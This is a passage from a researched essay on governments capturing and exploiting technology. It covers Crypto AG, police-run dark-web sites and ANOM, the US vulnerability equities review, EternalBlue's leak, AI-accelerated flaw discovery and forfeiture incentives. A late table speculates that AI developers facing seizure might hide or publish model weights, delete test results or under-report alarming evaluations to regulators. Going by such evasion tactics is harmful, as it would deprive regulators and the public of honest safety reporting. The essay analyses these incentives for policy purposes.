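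The secrecy had also kept the Swiss federal police from finding out who owned the company. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with it in 1994 and closed the case in 1995. By then, another part of the Swiss government had known who the owners were for more than a year.

Parliament was also poorly informed. The committee had asked about Bühler's allegations in 1994. In 2007 it received a fact sheet saying that American agencies were behind deliberate weaknesses in many manufacturers' equipment and that Switzerland could benefit from them, but nobody mentioned Crypto. In 2017 the head of the Swiss intelligence service refused to accept a written note on the matter. The defence minister learned of the matter in August 2019, two months after her intelligence service heard that journalists were investigating. The service had also destroyed correspondence with foreign partners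 between 2011 and 2014, against the rules. The inquiry could still reconstruct much of what had happened because old operational files had survived in a converted bunker.

### Police who ran criminals' services

Police have used the same method against criminals for much shorter periods. In June 2017, Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, an online drug market that people reached through the anonymity network Tor, and ran it for 27 days. In early July the FBI and its partners shut down AlphaBay, a larger market, and many of its users moved to Hansa. The Dutch police changed the site's software to record passwords and to copy messages before the site encrypted them. They collected about 10,000 addresses of buyers outside the Netherlands and gave them to Europol, the EU's police agency. People continued to buy drugs on the site while police ran it, although the officers banned sales of fentanyl,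 an especially lethal opioid.

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, compared what sellers did after AlphaBay and Hansa closed. Many AlphaBay sellers soon reappeared elsewhere under recognisable names. Hansa sellers were less likely to do so, which suggests that the takeover damaged trust more than an ordinary closure would have. However, some Hansa sellers may only have become better at hiding.

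In February 2015, the FBI seized Playpen, a website where users shared images of child sexual abuse, and kept it running for about two weeks while agents used hacking software to identify visitors hidden by Tor. By 2017, the FBI had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad, and said it had identified or rescued 55 abused American children. During those two weeks, however, users continued to exchange abuse images through a government server, and the children in the images had no say in the decision. Closing the site at once would have stopped the exchange on Playpen but left most of its users unidentified.

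Courts later had to decide how much the FBI must reveal about its software. In *United States v. Michaud*, a judge in Washington State ordered prosecutors to give the defence the full code, including the exploit. The prosecutors refused, and he excluded the evidence. In 2017 the government dropped the case instead of disclosing the code. Judges in other Playpen cases declined to order the same disclosure. Several appeals courts had doubts about the search warrant but allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on it in good faith.

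The FBI gained access to ANOM, a brand of encrypted phone, while it was still being developed, rather than capturing a working service. In 2018 an informant who was developing the phones offered them to the bureau, which arranged to receive a copy of every message. Criminals then sold the phones to one another as secure. By June 2021 about 12,000 phones had been in use in more than 100 countries, and police had collected 27 million messages. Police announced more than 800 arrests at once. They also said they had acted on more than 100 threats to people's lives, which shows how closely they had to monitor the messages once they were carrying them.

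A foreign country collected the ANOM messages and passed them to the FBI, and the United States promised not to name that country. German defendants argued that they could not check whether the surveillance had been lawful in that country. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that courts could use the messages anyway in serious cases.

### When to stop listening

A simple calculation helps explain why the CIA ran Crypto for 48 years and the Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days. Suppose that a captor gains *v* from each further month of listening and allows harm *c* by keeping the system running. Let *h* be the chance that someone exposes the operation that month, and *L* what the captor would then lose. Looking one month ahead, it should continue only if

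*v* − *c* > *hL*.

With invented values of 10 for *v*, 4 for *c* and 100 for *L*, keeping the system running makes sense as long as the monthly chance of exposure is below 6%. If the loss from exposure were three times as large, the limit would fall to 2%.

For the police, *L* is large because early exposure would warn suspects before they could be arrested, and *c* is obvious. The police also gain from announcing the operation at the right moment. American prosecutors said openly that they wanted the ANOM announcement to destroy criminals' confidence in encrypted phones. The CIA had no such reason to stop. Germany left when its own *L* rose, though the messages were as readable as before.

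Under the formula, if the captor in the example ignores the harm and treats *c* as zero, it will tolerate a 10% chance of exposure instead of 6%. The CIA history largely avoids the questions of what American officials knew about assassinations and other atrocities by governments whose messages they were reading, and whether they kept quiet to protect their access. The harm also included Bühler's nine months in an Iranian prison, a risk he had never agreed to take.

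Honest companies also lose trust. The Swiss firm that bought Crypto's brand and international business in 2018 said it had known nothing about the CIA's involvement, but the government suspended its general export licence. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that Switzerland could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. If other governments draw the same conclusion, every exporter of security equipment will lose sales because of what Crypto did. The damage is hard to measure and may be smaller than expected, since Iran resumed buying from Crypto and more than a dozen countries were still using its products in 2020.

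Police operations tend to end in court, where defendants have reason to question how evidence was obtained and judges can exclude it. Even then, the government may drop a prosecution to keep its method secret, as it did in *Michaud*. Intelligence operations have no defendants, so outside review depends on an insider choosing to disclose them, which took 26 years in Switzerland.

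## Software exploits and secret files lost from government custody

Intelligence agencies keep software vulnerabilities secret because they lose their access once their targets find out. The CIA hid its ownership of Crypto AG for the same reason, but it could sell rigged machines to some governments and sound ones to others. A flaw in a popular program affects everyone who runs it, including hospitals, companies and armed forces in the agency's own country.

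Agencies find some vulnerabilities themselves and buy others from private companies, so most are not strictly seized. Agencies face much the same choice about how to dispose of them as they do with seized technology, but they cannot remove the danger by destroying what they hold. If an agency deletes its exploit, others can still find the flaw. Only the software's maker can remove the flaw, by issuing a patch that users then have to install, so telling the maker is roughly equivalent to destroying a seized bomb.

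### How the American equities review works

The US government has had an equities review since 2010 but at first kept the rules secret. The White House released a public charter for the review on 15 November 2017, as Sauter reported in *Document* (2017). The review covers zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about.

An agency that finds or acquires a zero-day submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and a losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council. The government should normally tell the maker within seven working days of a decision to disclose. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

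Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, the Treasury, and the departments of State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice and the NSA through Defense. Software makers and their customers have no seat, although Commerce and Homeland Security have some reason to speak for them. The members weigh four kinds of consideration:

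- Defence: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch.
- Operations: what the flaw is worth to spies, police or the military, and whether they have another way to get the same result.
- Industry: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.
- Foreign relations: how disclosure or secrecy would affect other governments.

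The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two honest boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw. A dissertation by Polley (2022), *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*, looked for a more methodical way to examine and improve the process.

The charter lets agencies keep some flaws from the full board, reporting them only to its chair. These exceptions cover sensitive operations and agreements with foreign or private partners, and are detailed in a classified annex. A similar gap had already appeared in 2016, when the FBI paid a company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit for review. An agency can therefore avoid review by paying to use a flaw without learning what the flaw is.

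The law requires a classified annual report to the congressional intelligence committees on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded from review and disclosed, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The public receives only an unclassified appendix. The appendix for fiscal year 2023, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, reports 39 disclosed flaws, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. ODNI could not report how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

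The ten reconsidered flaws show that the yearly review sometimes changes a decision. But it's hard to tell from the 39 disclosures in 2023 how often the agencies keep flaws. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. If the 2023 disclosures were 91% of the flaws considered that year, the government kept about four, but if they were 10%, it kept about 350. Even if the 91% figure is accurate, it is only partly reassuring, because the agency has most reason to keep the flaws that give access to the most computers. The figure also doesn't show whether the NSA used the disclosed flaws before disclosing them.

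### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years, and one former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they kept the exploit because it was very productive.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA hacking tools and offer others for sale. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. The release was close to 300 megabytes and included exploits for many other Windows flaws, according to an account that Snopes (2017) quoted. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. The group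 also seems to have known a good deal about the agency's staff. After the security consultant Jake Williams wrote about the Shadow Brokers, they correctly identified him as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit, a job he had never publicly disclosed (Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*).

WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread, appeared on 12 May. It was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It stopped spreading widely only after a security researcher activated a kill switch that evening. The attack disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says the health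 service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments within a week and emergency patients in five areas had to travel further for treatment. In December the White House blamed North Korea for the attack and said it had "cost billions" (Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017)).

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The malware first hit government bodies and critical infrastructure in Ukraine, then spread uncontrolled through company networks worldwide, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers for this and other attacks, which had cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*).

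The usual estimates of total damage are $4 billion for WannaCry, from the risk-modelling firm Cyence, and $10 billion for NotPetya, from the US government. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled such figures for 21 large cyberattacks since 1998, found almost no information about how they were calculated. The losses that companies reported from NotPetya are firmer. Wired magazine lists $870 million for Merck, $400 million for FedEx, $384 million for Saint-Gobain, $300 million for Maersk and two smaller losses, for a total of about $2.3 billion. If the $10 billion estimate is right, victims not on the list lost the other $7.7 billion, which is possible but hard to check.

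Neither attack was the most expensive on record. In Johansmeyer's data, two email worms from 2003 and 2004 each cost more than $65 billion, and their makers did not need an exploit stolen from an intelligence agency.

### Who was responsible for the damage?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the government for "stockpiling" flaws that it could not protect, and compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles (Fortune (2017)). The comparison understates the problem in one respect. A stolen missile is missing from its depot, and the thief can fire it only once. A copied exploit leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and any number of people can use it. (The same is true of stolen model weights.)

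The attackers and the organisations that had not secured their systems shared the blame with the NSA. Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. British investigators found that the affected health organisations all had the same weaknesses and could have protected themselves with simple steps. NotPetya also had other ways of spreading, so removing EternalBlue would not have prevented all of the damage.

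Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, users would have had years to install the patch instead of two months, and many of the vulnerable machines would have been out of service by 2017. The NSA warned Microsoft only after it had lost control of the tool, but the warning probably prevented a much worse outcome, because without it the Shadow Brokers would have published an exploit for which no patch existed.

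### Chinese groups that copied American tools

A government can also lose control of an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group called Buckeye was using a version of an NSA tool by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. American prosecutors and other researchers have linked Buckeye to China. Symantec could not prove how the group got the tool, but thought it had most likely seen the tool in an attack and built its own version from the traces. Symantec considered theft from a poorly protected server or help from an insider less likely.

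In a similar case, the Israeli security company Check Point concluded in 2021 that a Chinese group known as APT31 had copied an American exploit from 2013 for another Windows flaw. Researchers had assumed that the group wrote the exploit itself, until Check Point compared it with the files that the Shadow Brokers had released. APT31 had built its copy by 2014 and used it from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported the attack to Microsoft, which suggests that the group used the copy against an American target. Here too, Check Point could not establish how the group got the exploit. It suggested that APT31 may have caught it during an attack on a Chinese network, watched an attack on someone else, or broken into the attackers' own equipment.

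These findings rest on similarities in code, which are good evidence of copying but weaker evidence of how the copying happened. If Symantec's explanation is right, more secure storage at the NSA would not have prevented the copying. Each time an agency uses an exploit against a capable opponent, it risks giving the opponent a copy, so it is most likely to lose the exploits it uses most against its strongest rivals.

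### The Iraqi papers of 2006

The US government published another set of dangerous secrets itself. After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces collected about 48,000 boxes of documents, far more than their translators could read. Republicans in Congress wanted the papers online, hoping that volunteers would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes that government analysts had missed. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, resisted, but the government opened a public website for them in March 2006.

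Within weeks UN weapons officials objected to a document with information about tabun and sarin, and the government removed it. In the autumn the site posted about a dozen papers on Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts told the New York Times that the papers contained bomb-building diagrams and calculations that went beyond what was publicly available elsewhere. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency had also complained. The government took down the whole site on 2 November, after the newspaper asked about it.

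There is no public evidence that anyone used the papers to build a weapon, and a government would need fissile material and a great deal of tacit knowledge to do so. But taking the site down could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Officials had also had several months to introduce a proper check after the warning about tabun and sarin.

This disclosure differed from telling Microsoft about a flaw, because a company can repair its software but nobody can change the physics of a nuclear weapon. Ordinary readers of the website could do nothing to reduce the danger. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could have used the information for defence, but the government could have given it to them privately.

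### The chance that someone else finds a flaw

An agency that keeps a vulnerability needs to know how likely others are to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016, using data from a private group of exploit developers. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile in a year.

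Suppose that the yearly chance of rediscovery is *r* and does not change. A flaw then survives one year with probability 1 − *r*, and *t* years with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance that someone else finds it within that time is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If others have a 5.7% chance each year of finding a flaw that an agency keeps, their chance of finding it within the average lifetime of 6.9 years is 1 − 0.943<sup>6.9</sup>, or about 33%. The agency would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of being the only one to find it.

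Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher estimate the same year in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Android, the Firefox and Chrome browsers, and the OpenSSL encryption library, and found that between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 3 years | Within 6.9 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
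| 5.7% (RAND) | 16% | 33% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 39% | 67% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 49% | 79% |
| 30% (illustrative) | 66% | 91% |

Both estimates could be right for the flaws they cover. RAND's data came from specialists who may have looked for flaws that others would miss. Herr and his colleagues studied popular software that many people were searching at the same time, often for rewards. RAND's figure probably leaves out some rediscoveries, because it counts only those that became public. It would not include a flaw that a foreign intelligence agency also found and kept secret.

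The formula also leaves out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue. Even at RAND's low rate, adding a 3% yearly chance of theft (an invented figure) would raise the chance of the secret getting out within 6.9 years from 33% to 46%.

### What AI has done to these rates

AI has almost certainly made rediscovery more likely, but the evidence is indirect, and the 30% in the table is not a measurement. The 2017 estimates date from a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. By 2026 many more people could search for flaws, and they were often using the same few models. Two teams that run the same model on the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws.

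*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview used already public flaws to produce eight distinct exploits within a few hours, for well under $20,000. Five years earlier, ten months passed between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack that used it. That gap is now three hours, while organisations still take an average of 243 days to install a patch.

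Attackers have also started to use AI to develop exploits for unknown flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google said it might have stopped the attacker from using the exploit on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

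Defenders are also finding more flaws. In September 2026, Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026) described an unprecedented number of patches and predicted that discoveries would keep rising, then fall as AI models ran out of flaws to find. Ofonagoro's *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) reported the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that police and spies may have fewer flaws to use if companies use AI to find and repair them first. Scarcity could also make agencies more reluctant to disclose the flaws they still have.

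Faster discovery makes disclosure riskier in the short run too. Attackers can use models to work out from a patch what it repairs, so they can have an exploit almost as soon as the maker publishes the update. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has usually given makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). A shorter deadline makes sense if someone else is likely to find the flaw soon.

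AI developers now also hold secret software flaws while they wait for repairs. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. When it later announced a disclosure dashboard, it reported 88 published advisories, according to the security company VulnCheck. Many of the other vulnerabilities were presumably still waiting for a patch. Unlike an intelligence agency, Anthropic intends to have the flaws repaired, but a thief who obtained the list could exploit any that were still unpatched.

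The US government has responded mainly by trying to get software flaws fixed faster. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI finds (Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts said the government's promises for it were overblown, although it could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that governments were "buying time" and that AI had exposed old problems more than it had created new ones (Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

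The equities review was still in place that September, when two former White House officials called for changes to it in *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026). The paper argues that the process for keeping flaws for offensive use cannot stay as it is when AI is about to uncover them in large numbers. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten agencies debate flaws one at a time and reconsider the ones they kept a year later. The process was not designed for thousands of discoveries, or for flaws whose chance of staying secret may change within months.

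### Is it right to keep any of them?

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, argued that the government needs some vulnerabilities to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation (2017)). Joyce had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit, so he knew what the flaws could do and had an interest in defending their use. Police similarly argue that encryption often leaves hacking as the only way into a suspect's phone.

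The agencies also argue that disclosure would be one-sided, because Russia and China would keep the flaws they hold secret. If few flaws appear in both American and rival collections, fixing one that the United States holds would rarely take one away from a rival. RAND's low rate supports this. China has also strengthened its position by requiring companies there, since September 2021, to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within two days, which could give its intelligence services an early look at them.

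This argument gets weaker as rediscovery becomes more common, because a rival is then more likely to have the same flaw as the Americans. It also never addressed theft or copying, which caused all three of the known losses above. In those cases, the NSA's secrecy left users exposed to a flaw that others might have found, and its work also supplied the exploits.

The agencies might also lose less from disclosure than they fear. If organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch, many targets will stay vulnerable for months after the maker releases it. But the most capable opponents, the ones Joyce had in mind, probably patch faster.

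Agencies keep the benefits of their exploits secret, so the public cannot weigh them, but a rough calculation shows when keeping an exploit could make sense. Suppose an exploit produces intelligence worth $100 million a year, and its escape would cause $14 billion of damage, the combined estimate for WannaCry and NotPetya. Keeping it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such an escape is below 0.7%. For a flaw in equipment that few people outside the target country use, where an escape might do $200 million of damage, the limit is 50%. All the inputs except the $14 billion are invented, and most escaped exploits will never do anything like that much harm. But the two limits differ so much that the agencies' argument is much stronger for specialised equipment than for a flaw in nearly every Windows computer.

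Even a software flaw worth keeping needs to be guarded better than EternalBlue was. Schneier on Security (April 2026) reported the leak of an iPhone hacking tool that may have come from the US government.

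## How profiting from a seizure changes the behaviour of both sides

An agency that benefits from what it seizes has a reason to seize more, and owners who expect a seizure have reasons to hide their property, destroy it or make a deal. Secrecy makes it almost impossible to measure how much this incentive increases seizures by intelligence agencies. But economists have measured its effect on American police departments, which can often keep the cash, cars and houses they take from suspects.

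### Who keeps forfeited property

The modern system dates from the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984, which let federal law enforcement agencies keep all the proceeds of forfeited property. The act also created *equitable sharing*, which lets local police hand seized property to a federal agency for forfeiture under federal law and receive up to 80% of the proceeds (90% until 1990). The police must spend this money on law enforcement, even if their state's law sends forfeited money to schools. Under the federal guidelines in Justia's *Definitions*, agencies that keep forfeited property for official use must use it directly in law enforcement work.

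Most of the controversy concerns civil forfeiture, in which the government brings a case against the property itself and does not have to convict anyone. The *Introduction* to a 2026 report on forfeiture by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against the practice, gives an example. In October 2020, police in Rochester, New York, took $8,040 in savings from the home of Cristal Starling, a food-cart vendor, because they believed it was her boyfriend's drug money. He was acquitted, but Starling missed a filing deadline and a court awarded the money to the government by default. When her case reached a federal appeals court, the judges remarked that the authorities "can pocket what they can seize by forfeit".

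Police and prosecutors control at least 90% of forfeiture proceeds in 32 states and at the federal level, according to the Institute for Justice's *Financial Incentive*. Another 12 states give them 45% to 80%, and six states and the District of Columbia give them nothing. The federal government has also begun keeping forfeited cryptocurrency as a long-term asset through the new Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, according to Blank Rome's *Understanding Cryptocurrency Forfeiture* (2025).

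### Do police seize more when they can keep more?

For *Finders Keepers* (2004), Baicker and Jacobson collected records of seizures under state law in Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, along with nationwide figures for equitable sharing, and matched them with county budgets. State rules for dividing the proceeds varied a good deal, with California giving 65% to law enforcement and New York giving 40% to the police agency.

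Police can gain less from a seizure than their share under the statute, because a county can cut the police budget after a good year for seizures. If police keep a share *s* of each seized dollar and the county cuts their budget by *o* for each of those dollars, they gain *s* − *o*. With a share of 65 cents and a cut of 30 cents, they gain 35 cents per dollar seized. With the federal share of 80 cents and a cut of a full dollar, they lose 20 cents.

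Counties did seem to cut budgets in this way. In the main estimate, they cut at least a dollar for every dollar from federal seizures, although the figure is imprecise. For every dollar from seizures under state law, they cut only about 25 to 40 cents, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That may be why local police often preferred the state route even when it gave them a smaller share.

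Police responded to how much they gained from seizures after any county cuts to their budgets. Where the state's share for police was ten percentage points higher, they seized about 19 cents more per resident each year under state law, plus another 9 cents if the state's counties made relatively small cuts. Together, these increases equal about a quarter of the $1.14 average. But this estimate comes from only five states, whose rules did not change during the study, so other differences between those states could explain some of it. In the broader national data on arrests, a share ten points higher went with about 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 people, or 4% of the average, but only in states where counties made small cuts.

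The incentive also seems to have affected which arrests police made. In states with generous rules, a smaller share of drug arrests were for selling. Baicker and Jacobson cite a report that in the 1980s New York police had orders to put roadblocks on the southbound lanes of a highway, where they could catch buyers with cash, instead of the northbound lanes, where they could catch sellers with drugs. The published version, Baicker and Jacobson (2007), adds that heroin prices rose, which suggests the extra policing made the drug trade more costly.

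Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams (2011), in *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit*, tested whether police use the federal programme to get around strict state laws. They compared average payments to 563 larger police and sheriff's departments from 2000 to 2004, controlling for violent crime, drug arrests and region. Departments received more federal money in states that demanded stronger proof or made the government disprove an owner's claim of innocence. The share of forfeiture proceeds that state law let departments keep had only a small effect. Among departments that received federal payments, those allowed to keep 25 percentage points more under state law received about 2 cents less per resident, or $2,000 a year in a city of 100,000, and this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

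The study could not show whether generous states had more forfeiture overall, because no national data on state forfeitures existed. The Institute for Justice partly funded the study but had no role in the analysis. In *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police*, Holcomb, Williams and colleagues (2018) later used payments to nearly 600 agencies from 2000 to 2012 and again concluded that financial rewards and legal burdens influence what police do.

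The best evidence in favour of letting police profit from seizures comes from a 1984 change in federal law that let police in many states keep more of what they seized. Before then, the median state let local police keep nothing, while a few, such as Texas and Florida, already let them keep a large share. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) compares what happened in the two groups after the change. Where police could now keep more, crime fell by about 17%, mainly because of fewer property crimes, and drug arrests rose by about 37%. Road deaths also rose, apparently because police spent less time on traffic. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. This is harder to accept because crack cocaine spread soon after 1984 and hit New York and California hard, two of the states where the law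 made the most difference.

Later studies did not find the same benefit. Kelly's *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue* used more than a decade of equitable sharing data and found no meaningful effect on crime. In 2015, New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture and stopped police from profiting from criminal forfeiture. *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime* (McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter, 2024) followed monthly crime rates over nine years and found that crime did not get worse there compared with other states. The Institute for Justice published Kelly's study and employed the New Mexico researchers, so more studies by people without a stake in reform would help. One state's experience also can't rule out a modest effect.

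Critics have firmer evidence that police try to raise money when local governments are short of it. The Institute for Justice reports that Kelly found signs of this in two studies, and that a 2024 study found more forfeiture where local governments had spent more on sports stadium subsidies. *To Serve and Collect* found that when local deficits grew, arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution rose in places where officials could easily keep forfeited property.

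Police may turn to another source of revenue when one is limited. Holcomb and colleagues cite a report that when Missouri directed forfeiture proceeds to education, its police used the federal programme more.

### Restricting spyware while buying it

Commercial spyware is software that governments buy from private companies to secretly read people's phones. In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, on a trade blacklist that limits its access to American technology. The FBI had already bought a Pegasus licence, though it later said it had only tested the product.

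In 2023, President Biden barred federal agencies from buying commercial spyware, but only if it posed a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. The following year, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company. Paragon's best-known product, Graphite, can break into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The government suspended the contract in October 2024, a week after news of it broke, according to the digital rights group Access Now.

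ICE revived the contract in August 2025, under President Trump. By then WhatsApp had found that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists, and researchers had confirmed some of the cases in Italy. That looks like the kind of foreign misuse the order was meant to address. In a letter to Democratic lawmakers on 1 April 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, acknowledged approving a spyware tool for investigations of fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. Lyons, whose own agency wanted the tool, had also certified that using it complied with the order, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

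It's unclear which tool Lyons meant. Access Now says it was Paragon's, but the letter named no company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign made spyware*. The government closed the Paragon contract on 20 January 2026, and in May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with the company. The department would not say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through someone else. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that the news site sued for the contract and received almost entirely blacked-out pages. In September, Congress was still looking into the deal, according to International Business Times UK's *ICE Authorised Commercial Spyware Later Linked to a Tool That Can Hack* (2026).

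The spyware case is better evidence of what happens after a restriction, when agencies that want the tool get to interpret the exceptions, than of why the restriction was imposed. Nothing in it suggests that the United States restricted spyware to get it for itself. Blacklisting NSO gave American agencies no new tools, and the stated reasons for it, the surveillance of journalists, activists and officials, were real.

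### What owners do when they expect a seizure

Owners have reacted to the prospect of seizure in several ways. The last column of this table is conjecture.

| Reaction | Documented case | What an AI developer might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy records | Officials at Bonn University tore up the register of German scientists in 1945 | Delete test results, which would cost little; deleting the weights would destroy the company's main asset |
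| Hide material | A German radio unit buried its receivers under a barracks | Hide a copy of the weights on a portable drive |
| Move | Wernher von Braun's rocket team surrendered to the Americans, partly for fear of the Soviets | Move staff and weights abroad, but not data centres |
| Bargain | Shiro Ishii traded his data for protection from prosecution | Offer the government access in return for permission to keep operating |
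| Publish first | Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, while the Senate was considering a bill that threatened private encryption | Publish the weights |

The first four cases come from the end of a lost war, when the owners had little left to protect and no court to appeal to. An AI company has customers, investors and lawyers, and its employees could go to prison for hiding or destroying evidence, so it would probably sue or negotiate first. Bargaining is therefore the least speculative reaction in the table. There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has destroyed, hidden or published a model to avoid a seizure. Publication is more likely to come from a lone researcher or a disgruntled employee than from a company that makes its money by selling access. Zimmermann later said that the bill had prompted the release, but he was giving the program away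 anyway.

Some peacetime evidence also suggests that people move property abroad to avoid seizure. Kantor and colleagues note that under the original version of a 1970 law against organised crime, criminals could move assets out of the country before the government seized them.

The captor's plans for the technology affect these choices. Ishii's offer would have been worthless to the Americans if they had intended to burn his data. A captor's plan to use the technology can also give its owner more reason to hide a copy. Suppose that hiding a copy costs the owner 12 and lowers the chance of losing the technology by ten percentage points. If the loss would cost the owner 100, hiding saves 10 on average, which is less than it costs. Now suppose the government would also share the technology with the owner's competitors, as Britain did with some German machine tools, and that this raises the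 loss to 150. Hiding then saves 15 on average, which is more than it costs.

Owners may also tell the authorities less. Yoshio Nishina asked the American occupation for permission to run a cyclotron, and the request may have led to the machine's destruction. Regulators of AI rely heavily on developers to test their own models and report what they find. If an alarming report could lead to a seizure, a developer might test less thoroughly or describe the results more vaguely. This too is conjecture, but either response would take less effort than anything in the table and be harder to detect.

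Some owners would presumably stop building the technology at all, much as the fall in property crime after 1984 suggests that some thieves gave up. A safety regulator might welcome that, but an agency that hoped to use the next model would not. This conflict is one argument for separating the officials who order seizures from the agencies that would use the seized technology.

### How far the comparison with police goes

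Many police forfeitures are small. Half of the cash forfeitures in 24 states were worth less than $1,678, according to the Institute for Justice's *Civil Forfeiture Keeps Raking in Billions of Dollars* (2026), while hiring a lawyer for a simple case costs about $3,300. Most owners never get a hearing. A frontier AI developer could afford to fight in court for years, which would make seizing its technology for profit much harder.

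The sums also matter mainly to local budgets. In the five states that Baicker and Jacobson studied most closely, state and federal seizures together made up almost 7% of county police budgets. Kantor and colleagues report that forfeited money can make up 20% of the budget in some departments. National security agencies get their money from Congress, and seizing a model would not pay anyone's salary. They would gain the model's ability to find software flaws, analyse intelligence or plan operations. The police studies make it more plausible that such a gain would influence decisions, but they can't show by how much.

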